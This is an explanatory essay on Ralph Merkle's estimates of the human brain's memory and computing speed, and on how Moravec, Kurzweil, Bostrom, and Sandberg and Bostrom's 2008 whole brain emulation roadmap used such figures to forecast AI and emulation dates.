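# Ralph Merkle's estimates of the brain's computing power and memory, and their influence on forecasts of AI and brain emulation

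## How Merkle estimated the brain's speed and memory

Ralph Merkle, an American computer scientist and one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, estimated the human brain's memory and computing power in two short articles. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) put its memory at somewhat over 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989) put its computing power at between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. Forecasters of artificial intelligence use numbers like these to guess when computers will have enough raw speed to match a person. Researchers who want to emulate a brain, by scanning a particular one and running a software model that behaves as the original would, use them to guess how large a computer they would need.

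Both articles appeared in the newsletter of the Foresight Institute, an organisation led by the engineer Eric Drexler that aimed to prepare people for nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom. The editor of *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) introduced Merkle as someone whose interests ran from neurophysiology to computer security. By June 1989, when he posted the energy article to an online discussion group before it was printed, he was writing from Xerox PARC, the copier company's research centre in Palo Alto. Each article was a page or two of arithmetic with a handful of references, and Merkle did not claim great precision.

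### Neurons and units

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called nerve impulses, along a thin fibre called the axon. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, it makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire its own impulse.

Computer engineers measure speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second, meaning arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts). The two do not convert exactly, because an instruction may do more or less work than a floating-point operation. Merkle thought neither unit suited the brain and proposed two of his own. One is the synapse operation, which is one impulse arriving at one synapse. The other is the total distance the brain's impulses travel in a second. "Operations per second" therefore means different things in different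 estimates, and sometimes within the same article.

### The energy estimate

Merkle's main argument is that the brain's limited power supply restricts how much impulse traffic it can sustain. The brain cannot compute unless impulses carry information from synapse to synapse, and moving an impulse takes energy. Dividing the brain's power by the energy needed to move one impulse a fixed distance therefore gives an upper limit on this traffic. The method is attractive because this step requires no count of neurons or synapses and no theory of what they compute.

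Merkle took the brain's power use, 25 watts, from a standard neuroscience textbook and cut it to 10 watts, reasoning that a significant fraction does no useful computation. He gave no calculation for the cut. If he had used all 25 watts, his final figure would have been two and a half times higher.

Estimating the energy used per operation takes more steps. Myelin, a fatty insulating sheath, covers many axons, with a gap about every millimetre. An impulse travels by jumping from one gap, or node of Ranvier, to the next. Merkle called each jump a Ranvier op.

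The axon's membrane separates electrical charge, so it stores energy like a capacitor. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 60 millivolts below the outside. Sodium ions are also more concentrated outside, which pushes them inward as strongly as another 50 millivolts would, so the effective voltage is about 110 millivolts. When an impulse passes, sodium rushes in and discharges the membrane, which the cell must then recharge.

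How large is the capacitor? Nerve membrane has a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre. A fairly small node, with an area of 30 square microns, therefore comes to 3 × 10^-13 farads. The insulated stretch beside it is about 500 times longer than the node, but myelin lowers its capacitance per unit of area about 250 times, so the whole stretch adds only twice the node's own amount. Node and stretch together make 9 × 10^-13 farads. The energy in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage:

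E = ½CV² = ½ × (9 × 10^-13) × (0.11)² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

A brain with 10 watts to spend, which is 10 joules each second, can then afford at most

10 ÷ (5 × 10^-15) = 2 × 10^15 Ranvier ops per second.

Most of Merkle's choices make this figure too high rather than too low, which suits an upper bound. He picked a small node, left out thicker fibres and fibres without myelin, which use more energy, and ignored other factors that raise the energy of each impulse. But he also cut the power from 25 watts to 10, which lowers the figure, so it is not a strict upper bound. Merkle judged it unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

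### From Ranvier ops to synapse operations

Merkle measured his ceiling in Ranvier ops, each a millimetre of signal travel. To compare it with estimates in synapse operations, he needed the average distance between synapses, which, he remarked, neuroscience texts do not normally give. He inferred it from vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse delays a signal by about one millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It also travels perhaps 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. This gives one synapse per millimetre, so one synapse operation equals one Ranvier op.

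This is the weakest step in the article. The signal could cross at most a hundred synapses, and only if the delays took up all the time and travel between synapses took none. If the true number is ten, synapses lie ten millimetres apart on the route and the ceiling falls to 2 × 10^14 synapse operations per second. Branching could raise the ceiling, because one impulse can reach synapses on many branches of an axon at once. The conversion needs the number of synapses per millimetre of fibre, which cannot be worked out from the number a signal crosses one after another. The 2 × 10^15 figure has reasonable physics behind it as a count of jumps between nodes, but using it as a count of synapse operations depends on a guess about wiring.

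### Two cross-checks and the published range

Merkle also estimated the brain's speed in two other ways. The simpler was to multiply the number of synapses, roughly 10^15, by the rate at which each receives impulses, about 10 per second. This gives 10^16 synapse operations per second, which is five times the energy limit, a difference Merkle considered slight.

The other route goes through the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, which researchers understood better than most of the nervous system. Its output cells, the ganglion cells, mainly compare the light falling on a small patch with the light in the ring around it, which neuroscientists call a centre-surround computation. Merkle assumed that one such comparison takes about 100 analog additions (sums of continuously varying quantities) and that a cell makes it about 100 times a second, so each cell performs 10,000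 additions per second. The optic nerve has about a million axons, one for each ganglion cell, so the whole retina does about 10^10 additions per second.

Merkle scaled up his estimate for the retina to the whole brain by comparing their numbers of nerve cells. The retina has about 10^8 and the brain between 10^10 and 10^12, or 100 to 10,000 times as many, which gives 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain. He noted that this agreed well with the estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had already worked through the approach at greater length. The method assumes that an average neuron elsewhere in the brain does about as much computing as one in the retina, and Merkle offered no evidence for this. The hundredfold spread in the answer comes entirely from uncertainty about how many neurons the brain has.

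From these results Merkle concluded that it "seems reasonable" to put the brain's raw power between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. He gave no rule for combining them, but the source of each end of the range can be inferred. The top is the estimate from counting synapses. The bottom is the middle value of the estimate scaled up from the retina, which he must also have meant when he called the energy estimate two orders of magnitude greater than the retinal one. He left out the lowest retinal value, 10^12, without comment. The top of the range exceeds the upper limit he derived from the brain's energy use, but is within the factor of ten he allowed for error.

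The retina scale-up counts analog additions, while the synapse count counts arriving impulses, so the range is not an error bar around a single quantity. Merkle used this difference to explain the gap, arguing that an analog addition seems intuitively more powerful than a synapse operation, so it is no surprise that the brain performs fewer additions. He may well be right, but anyone estimating how big a computer would match the brain still has to decide which kind of operation the computer must reproduce, and that choice changes the answer by about a factor of a thousand.

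### The memory figure

Merkle took the figure of 10^9 bits from "How Much Do People Remember?", a 1986 study in *Cognitive Science* by the psychologist Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. In his article, Merkle brought Landauer's estimate to a new audience and argued that it was important.

Merkle compared Landauer's estimate with older ones based on the brain's hardware. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, had calculated 10^20 bits by adding up all the nerve impulses of a lifetime. Others counted synapses, between 10^13 and 10^15 of them, and assumed that each could hold a few bits. Merkle objected that the brain is highly redundant and poorly understood, and that having many synapses does not show that all of them add to memory. Landauer avoided the problem by measuring functional memory, the information that tests can show a person has retained. He treated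 memory as a telephone line from the past to the future, and used information theory to calculate its capacity from what goes in and what comes out.

Landauer drew on his own and other researchers' experiments, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, the experimenters tested them, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory could raise the score. Often a second group took the same test without having seen or heard the material. Subtracting this group's score removed whatever an intelligent person could have guessed. Landauer then divided the amount retained by the time people had spent on the material.

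In one of the tests, people filled in missing words in a passage. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, reports that people new to the passage got 48 per cent right, while those who had earlier read it whole got 63 per cent. Landauer calculated the number of bits retained per word as the base-2 logarithm of 63/48, which is about 0.4. At a reading speed of about three words a second, that makes 1.2 bits per second.

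For pictures he used a different model, which *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* later reused. In this model, each picture gets a random code of a certain number of bits, and people make mistakes when two pictures happen to share a code. Longer codes are less likely to match, so the code length that would account for people's performance can be calculated from their error rate. This gave an estimate of 2.3 bits per second for pictures.

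Merkle summarised these results as "very nearly two bits per second" under every condition, but the rates varied more than that suggests. By Smith's account, they lay between 1 and 3 bits per second. Even so, a difference of no more than a factor of three is striking for materials as different as prose and photographs.

Seventy years of 16-hour days contain about 1.5 × 10^9 waking seconds. Over that time, a person would take in about 2.9 × 10^9 bits at two bits per second, or about 1.8 × 10^9 bits at the reading rate of 1.2 bits per second. Smith gives Landauer's own lifetime total as 2 × 10^9 bits.

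People also forget. Landauer's rough estimate, which he admitted was uncomfortable, was that one part in 10^9 of the store fades each second. If r bits arrive per second and a fraction λ of the store fades per second, then after T seconds the store holds

(r/λ) × (1 − e^(−λT)) bits.

With r = 2, λ = 10^-9 and T = 1.5 × 10^9, this comes to about 1.5 × 10^9 bits, roughly half the total without forgetting. Merkle's "somewhat over" 10^9 is consistent with both figures, and he claimed accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

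Merkle acknowledged some of the tests' omissions. Landauer had not measured the information a person takes in when learning to ride a bicycle, so the total excludes motor skill. It also excludes working memory, the small store that holds what one is thinking about. Smith also found a fault in the information theory, which is that the share of words people guess correctly does not determine the number of bits per word. If half the words in a passage are obvious and the other half could each be any of 64 equally likely words, people will guess about half of them correctly. Landauer's method would give one bit per word, but the true average is three. Smith's rough correction raises the lifetime figure to about 10^10 bits.

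He also pointed out that the brain may use ten stored bits for every bit that shows up in a test. Landauer's number measures what a person can be shown to know, so a computer that copied the brain's own way of storing things might need far more memory. The cognitive scientist Lawrence Hunter had already criticized the estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), and Landauer made this distinction in the title of his published reply that year, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

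Merkle, writing that same year, drew a conclusion about hardware anyway. He was interested in how small the number was and how estimates had fallen as methods improved. He thought it suggested that a device with human skills would need little more hardware than already existed, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". A few hundred megabytes may be enough to hold what a person has learned, but the machinery that uses this knowledge may need more, and the 1988 article doesn't estimate how much.

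### What the numbers were for

In the speed article, Merkle also compared the brain with computers. IBM was then building a parallel computer, the TF-1, with a planned speed of 10^12 floating-point operations per second, a tenth of the low end of his range for the brain if the difference in units is ignored. He wrote that hardware faster than the brain would follow soon, but that software "remains a major challenge". In the longer term, he expected nanotechnology to yield a desktop computer that could perform 10^25 gate operations per second and, with suitable software, would have the abilities of a billion to a trillion human beings. Those multiples are 10^25 divided by the two ends of his range. The division counts one logic gate operation as equal to a synapse operation or an analog addition, but a digital machine needs dozens of gates to add even two small numbers, so the multiples are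 generous.

Thomas Donaldson, who wrote software for parallel computers and had contributed to the same newsletter, responded to the article on a cryonics mailing list. He wrote that he might find reasons to doubt the figure by as much as a factor of ten, but he considered that trivial. He thought a much more important question, which the article raised only implicitly, was what the figure signified. A computer needs software and a suitable architecture, meaning a way of connecting its gates to do the job. A machine built for one problem will outperform an equally complex machine built for another on that problem, so a single speed score is a poor measure of what either can do. He added that much of what engineers knew about conventional serial computers might not apply to parallel ones.

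In his reply, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989), Merkle conceded nearly all of this. He agreed that software and architecture were real problems but said both would be solved. At worst, engineers could image a brain with molecular precision, work out what each local piece does, copy the pieces, and connect them in the original pattern without understanding it. He thought it more likely that knowledge of the brain and experience with writing intelligent programs would grow together until they produced a working system.

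He had a better answer on how to compare machines. He argued that for any task people already do, the brain proves that a device with its raw capacity can do it. A device designed for the same task with a million times that capacity should do it a million times faster, or do a million instances at once. He got the factor of a million by comparing delays of about a millisecond in biological systems with delays of less than a nanosecond in the computers he expected.

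The argument holds if engineers can borrow the brain's design, a condition Merkle stated in a parenthesis: "Assuming I can peek at your design". Without that, the estimate gives the size of a machine that would be sufficient if somebody knew how to build it, but doesn't show when anybody will know how. Donaldson's question about significance therefore still largely applies to anyone who predicts a date directly from the speed figure.

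Merkle gave no date for human-level AI in either article. At the end of his reply to Donaldson, he said he was unimpressed by the fear that such machines would turn on their masters. He was more concerned that they would do roughly what their builders designed them to do, and that the people setting the tasks might not be "someone we like very much". He wrote that people ought to think about this beforehand, and that he had written the paper because they first had to know such machines were possible.

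## Human-equivalent hardware in the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom

Three better-known forecasters, Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, attached dates to estimates like Merkle's. Each estimated how many operations per second (ops) the brain performs, then extrapolated past growth in computer speed to find the year when human-equivalent hardware should arrive. Such hardware matches the brain's raw speed, whatever software it runs. The growth is called Moore's law, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Forecasters apply the law more loosely, to speed or speed per dollar.

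Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom used other estimates in their published calculations, although Merkle's figures would have worked for the first step. The clearest link is from Moravec to Merkle.

### Scaling up the retina

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traced his interest in the question to the early 1970s, when he was writing programs for stereoscopic vision and found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow. He compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about 10^12 ops. AI researchers then had machines of about 10^6 ops and thought the estimate horribly pessimistic. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

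For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started again from the retina. He compared its detection of edges and motion with similar steps in computer vision and estimated its work at 10^9 ops. He then scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 ops for the whole brain, which implies a brain with 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina.

In his energy article, published the following year, Merkle cited two pages of *Mind Children* and thanked Moravec for comments. He found that their retinal estimates agreed, but the agreement is partly luck. Merkle assumed that a ganglion cell repeats its computation 100 times a second, a figure he got from the computer vision researcher Tom Binford. That is ten times the rate in Moravec's published calculation, where the retina processes ten images a second. But the middle of Merkle's range for the ratio of brain size to retina size is 1,000,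 a tenth of Moravec's ratio, so the two differences cancel.

Ten years later Moravec raised his estimate tenfold. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina performs a million edge or motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. This time he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He took the brain to be 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops.

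Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected to the change in the journal's *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that tissues differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and that by neuron count the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but on his own numbers it would be too large. Moravec answered that evolution can as easily build two small neurons as one twice the size, with the same materials and energy, so he expected it to maximize computation per unit of volume. He admitted that the retina is not typical, because it has to be thin and transparent. That may have forced it to pack in more computation than ordinary brain tissue, or the rest of the brain, free of that constraint, may have evolved better designs. He could not tell which. The choice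 between volume and neuron count changes the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100.

Moravec checked his estimate against one outside case, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs use about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a person. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since Moravec had no separate measure of Kasparov's efficiency. If his estimate had been ten times higher, the fraction would have been 1 in 300, which would have sounded about as plausible.

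Both of the other forecasters took over the 10^14. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used it as his lower bound, citing a preview of Moravec's next book that Moravec had put online. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, redid the sum by weight, counting only the fifth of the retina's thickness that processes images, and set two further estimates beside it:

- Lloyd Watts, who built working models of the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which gives about 10^14 for the whole.
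- A simulation at the University of Texas reproduced the function of 10^4 neurons in the cerebellum with about 10^8 calculations per second. For 10^11 neurons that comes to 10^15.

Kurzweil thought the three estimates corroborated one another because they were similar, and he adopted 10^16 to be conservative. Their agreement makes a gross error in any one of them less likely. But each is based on a region that researchers already understood fairly well and on the assumption that the rest of the brain computes at the same rate, so their agreement does not test that assumption.

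### Counting synapses

The other common method is to count synapses, as Merkle did. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gave 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. That is only twice Merkle's 10^16, although Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses and one-twentieth the rate. Sandberg also got 10^16, by dividing the cortex into about 10^8 columns of neurons, linking each to one per cent of the others, and assuming that each link carried 100 nerve impulses a second.

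In his 2005 book, Kurzweil again multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 events a second, but now allowed 1,000 calculations for each event, to capture the complicated way in which a neuron combines its inputs. The result is about 10^19 calculations a second. He thought this level of detail might be necessary for uploading, or emulating a particular person's brain, but that 10^14 to 10^16 calculations a second would likely be enough to reproduce human abilities in general.

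Bostrom also used a synapse count to set his upper bound. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. This gives 2.5 × 10^17, which he wrote as 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be detectable above the brain's background noise, which makes much of their signaling redundant.

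Bostrom's two bounds differ by a factor of 1,000. He took the upper bound, 10^17 ops, to be enough for a computer to simulate every neuron individually. The lower bound, 10^14 ops, allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. This bound assumes that programmers can replace a block of a thousand neurons with an efficient program that does the same work. To write such a program, they must know what the block does. Bostrom recognized that if people can learn this only by first building a whole simulated brain, the efficient programs will come too late to bring human-level AI any closer.

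### Merkle's absence from the derivations

Bostrom cited Moravec for the lower bound and gave no source for the synapse count. He did not list Merkle in the references of his 1998 paper or of Bostrom (1997), an earlier version with the same brain estimates. Moravec listed only two references in his own 1998 paper, an overview of nanoelectronics and his forthcoming book, and he did not mention Merkle in his 2004 account of how his predictions developed.

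Kurzweil knew Merkle's work on nanotechnology well enough to have him review the nanotechnology part of the 2005 book. But where Kurzweil derives the brain's speed and memory, he credits Moravec, Watts and the Texas simulation, and shows no sign of using Merkle's estimates. The Foresight Institute, whose newsletter had printed those estimates, later published an article that introduced a unit named after Kurzweil, equal to 10^16, for comparing computers with the human brain.

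None of these derivations contains anything like Merkle's energy estimate. Their numbers resemble his only in the retina and synapse calculations, which he had offered just as cross-checks.

### From speeds to dates

A date depends on the kind of computer as well as on the brain estimate.

| Forecast | Brain speed (ops) | Computer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 machine | 2020 to 2030 |
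| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 machine | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower bound | 10^14 | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper bound | 10^17 | fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | fastest supercomputer | early 2010s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 machine | 2020 to 2025 |

Moravec and Bostrom both started from 10^14 operations per second in the same year, but their forecasts were about two decades apart. Moravec saw no reason why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to make one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so he forecast when the hardware would become inexpensive. Bostrom forecast when the best experimental computer in the world would reach that speed, and added that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to a similar one. The later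 end of Kurzweil's range for a $1,000 machine assumes that the existing trend continues, while the earlier end assumes specialized chips and the use of idle computers on the internet. He expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware.

Bostrom's extrapolation is simple enough to repeat. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops, and he considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months. The wait is

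doubling time × log₂(brain speed ÷ 1.5 × 10^12).

For 10^14, this is about six doublings, which gives 2004 or 2007. For the upper bound, the dates he printed fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17 better than 10^17. Using 10^17 would make them one or two years earlier.

Merkle's energy estimate can be put into the same formula if the difference in units is ignored, though Bostrom did not do this calculation. Merkle's figure of 2 × 10^15 is about 1,300 times the speed of the 1997 machine, or 10.4 doublings. Computers would then have matched the brain in about 2008 if speed doubled every 12 months, or 2013 if it doubled every 18 months. The bottom of his published range, 10^13, gives 2000 or 2002, and the top, 10^16, gives 2010 or 2017. This thousandfold range equals ten doublings, which take 10 years at the faster pace and 15 at the slower.

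Forecasters liked this feature of exponential growth because large errors in their estimates of the brain would change their dates relatively little. Kurzweil, who expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, calculated that an estimate too low by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by only about eight years, and one too low by a factor of a billion by about 21. In a later essay, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom remarked that "the exact numbers don't matter much here". He assumed a doubling time of two years and expected the best supercomputer to reach his upper-end estimate before 2019.

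Bostrom's dates then depend entirely on the hardware trend. In his 1998 paper, he thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. Both dates for his upper bound fall after that, so by his own standard they needed a separate argument about what engineers could physically build. He mentioned several promising chip technologies but did not work out dates from them.

Hardware reached the lower bound on schedule. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops, past Moravec's figure. That is one doubling every 13 months since 1997. He also noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had presented the case for superintelligence in the first third of the century without meaning to deny that there was a case against it, and that he gave it less than a 50 per cent chance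 by 2033.

### Why memory drops out

None of these dates depends on a memory estimate. Bostrom's explanation was that computers have historically had roughly one byte of memory for each operation per second. A synapse that passes on 100 signals a second would have to store 100 bytes for memory to be as limiting as speed, and he thought one byte more reasonable. A computer fast enough to simulate every neuron would therefore have more memory than it needed. Moravec's shortcut reduces the computation a thousandfold, which makes memory the larger requirement by perhaps a factor of ten. But a program that replaces a thousand neurons should also need less storage than the neurons did, and Bostrom expected this to make up the difference.

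Moravec (1998) makes a similar calculation in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, the preview that Bostrom drew on. One byte for each of 10^14 synapses makes 100 million megabytes, which matches the 100 million MIPS. Merkle's figure for human memory, about 10^9 bits, would make the requirement smaller still. At one megabyte per MIPS, a computer that performs 10^14 operations per second has nearly a million times that much memory.

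Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy human-equivalent memory by about 2018. Experts in fields from chess to medicine seem to master about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, such as board positions or meanings of words. He guessed that these make up as little as one per cent of what a person knows, which gives 10^7 chunks, and allowed a million bits for each, for a total of 10^13 bits. He allowed 10^18 bits for a copy of every connection in the brain.

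Kurzweil's figure of 10^13 bits for what he called "functional memory" is about ten thousand times Landauer's estimate. The million bits he allowed for each chunk could account for nearly all of the difference, since Landauer's total spread over 10^7 chunks would be only about 100 bits each. Kurzweil based his allowance on his experience designing systems to store such knowledge, not on tests of memory. This approach suits an estimate of how much memory a computer would need, but his total depends on one designer's experience and a guess that expert knowledge is about one per cent of what a person knows.

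### Was hardware holding AI back?

The date when hardware matches the brain helps predict when AI will arrive only if slow computers are the main obstacle. Moravec argued from history that they were. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS, because research groups multiplied and bought ever cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and they began to read text, recognize speech and drive vehicles across the country. Bostrom adopted the same explanation for AI's disappointments in the 1970s and 1980s.

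The economist Robin Hanson questioned this in the published commentary. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, he asked, why not fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest? If it depends on the fastest computer any of them has, he said, Moravec needed to show what that computer had been, since some AI groups seemed to have had large parallel machines before 1990.

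Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they saw that processor speed limited progress there. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs mainly lacked knowledge, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster computers to help with that.

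Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a real supercomputer, and that the parallel machines had been disappointing. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot program onto one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, when the workstation on his desk did 20. As for knowledge, he thought McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in hoping to get intelligence from the conscious part of thought alone. He argued that most thought is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

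Hanson asked whether this conceded the point, since terabytes of knowledge might not accumulate as fast as hardware improved. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers 100 trillion ops overnight, but he maintained that computer power set the pace under existing conditions.

He then sketched a model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The researchers succeed in year 20. If their funders keep only ten of them and spend the savings on supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14, and the ten succeed then if they have made all the necessary discoveries. Moravec doubted that they could, because progress takes a great deal of trial and error by many people. Hanson answered that Moravec still needed to specify how many trials AI requires and how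 fast a given number of researchers and machines can carry them out. Without those figures, Moravec was simply assuming that the thousand researchers would succeed in the year their computers became fast enough, which was the assumption Hanson had asked him to defend.

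## Merkle's work in the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation

Hanson objected to Moravec's forecast on the grounds that AI may need discoveries that fast computers do not supply. Whole brain emulation would avoid part of this problem, because its builders would need a detailed scan of a brain and good models of its small parts, but no theory of how those parts produce intelligence. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out what such a project would require and when computers might be ready for it.

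Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap followed a two-day workshop in May 2007 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Merkle and Hanson attended, and the roadmap includes additions that participants suggested. In its appendices, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed two of Merkle's works from 1989. They listed his estimates of the brain's speed from one, and described the other, a report on how to map the brain's wiring, as the first careful analysis of brain emulation. They did not use either work to calculate their forecast dates.

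### Why copying takes more computing

Copying a brain may take far more computing than matching its abilities. Moravec's low estimate assumes efficient programs, which programmers can write only if they know what each block of neurons does. People building an emulation don't need this knowledge, but without it their computer must simulate every part of the brain, including any that a better-informed programmer would leave out.

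Sandberg and Bostrom ranked emulations by how small their simulated parts are, using an eleven-level scale adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. At level 1, a programmer writes the brain's functions directly, as in traditional AI. At level 11, the computer tracks quantum interactions within and between molecules. Higher-numbered levels require far more computing but less understanding of the brain, because scientists know basic mechanics much better than what brain regions compute.

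Emulation is feasible only if there is some level below which the details can be ignored or summarised by a simple rule. Sandberg and Bostrom called this scale separation. Computers have it, so software can mimic an old machine by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents in its circuits. Nobody can predict the large-scale motion of a turbulent fluid without simulating the small-scale motion too, because turbulence has no such separation. In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was that emulating a brain would require level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought a first emulation might need some features of levels 8 or 9, which include the states and positions of protein complexes.

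### How the roadmap's dates work

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the required speed as

number of parts × operations per part per time step × time steps per second.

At level 5, for example, the model divides the neurons into 10^15 small compartments and tracks the voltages, currents and ion channels in each. At 1,000 operations per compartment and 10,000 steps a second, this requires 10^22 FLOP/s. The roadmap then extends past trends in computer prices to find the year when $1 million would buy that speed. A dollar buys ten times as much computing every 3.7 years on the faster trend, for supercomputers, and every 6.4 years on the slower one, for commodity computers.

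| Level | What the model tracks | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes) | Year, faster trend | Year, slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | individual neurons and their impulses | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | electrical state within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2044 | 2087 |
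| 10 | single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111 | 2201 |

The printed speed for level 4 contains an error. Its inputs are 10^15 connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed figure. Correcting it would delay the level 4 dates by about four or six years. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their numbers were order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", and they thought exact numbers unnecessary because a tenfold error would move a date by only about five years.

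The choice of trend and the budget both matter more. The choice of trend shifts the level 5 date by 35 years. A budget of $1 billion makes the dates 11 years earlier on the faster trend and 19 years earlier on the slower one, so even the later level 5 date becomes 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, reused these computing requirements in a model that also allowed for delays in scanning and neuroscience. He ran 100,000 scenarios with randomly chosen levels, budgets and rates of progress. Emulation arrived before 2064 in half of the scenarios where it arrived at all. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of scenarios, and neuroscience in 35 per cent. He described the results as largely a combination of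 his own guesses. This model does not use Merkle's speed estimates either.

### Merkle's figures beside the roadmap's

The appendix on the brain's computing capacity has a table of 18 estimates, including Kurzweil's and Bostrom's. Merkle has two rows, one for his energy estimate of 2 × 10^15 operations per second and one for his retina scale-up, 10^12 to 10^14. Beside the energy estimate, Sandberg and Bostrom put his range of 10^13 to 10^16 in brackets, as if it were the uncertainty of that one method, although Merkle had drawn it from all his methods together. His figures are near the bottom of the table's range, which extends to 10^28 FLOP/s for an estimate that treats the protein filaments inside neurons as computing elements.

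Level 4 requires 500 times the speed of Merkle's energy estimate, mostly because the roadmap's computer updates every connection every millisecond, even though impulses seldom arrive. Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 operations per second, divided among 10^15 connections, allow 1,000 per connection, or one per time step. Merkle's 2 × 10^15 impulses per second, divided among the same number of synapses, come to two per synapse. A program that updated a connection only when an impulse reached it could save much of the computer's work, though handling each arrival might take several operations.

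If Sandberg and Bostrom had used Merkle's figure, their $1 million dates would have been about 2009 and 2025 instead of 2019 and 2042. Level 5, however, requires five million times the speed Merkle estimated, because the computer must also calculate what happens inside each neuron between impulses, which he never tried to count.

For memory, Sandberg and Bostrom cited Landauer directly and did not cite Merkle's 1988 article. The difference is far larger here, as Level 4 needs 8,000 terabytes, tens of millions of times the few hundred megabytes that Merkle took from Landauer. But Landauer estimated how much people could show they remembered, while an emulation has to store the structure that holds the memories. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed eight bytes for each connection, four to record where it leads and four for its current state. Since nobody knows which connections hold which memories,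 the builders cannot leave any out.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer. A true emulation would recall the event or report that it could not. Neither the diary nor a few hundred megabytes of remembered facts contains nearly enough information to determine the state of the person's brain.

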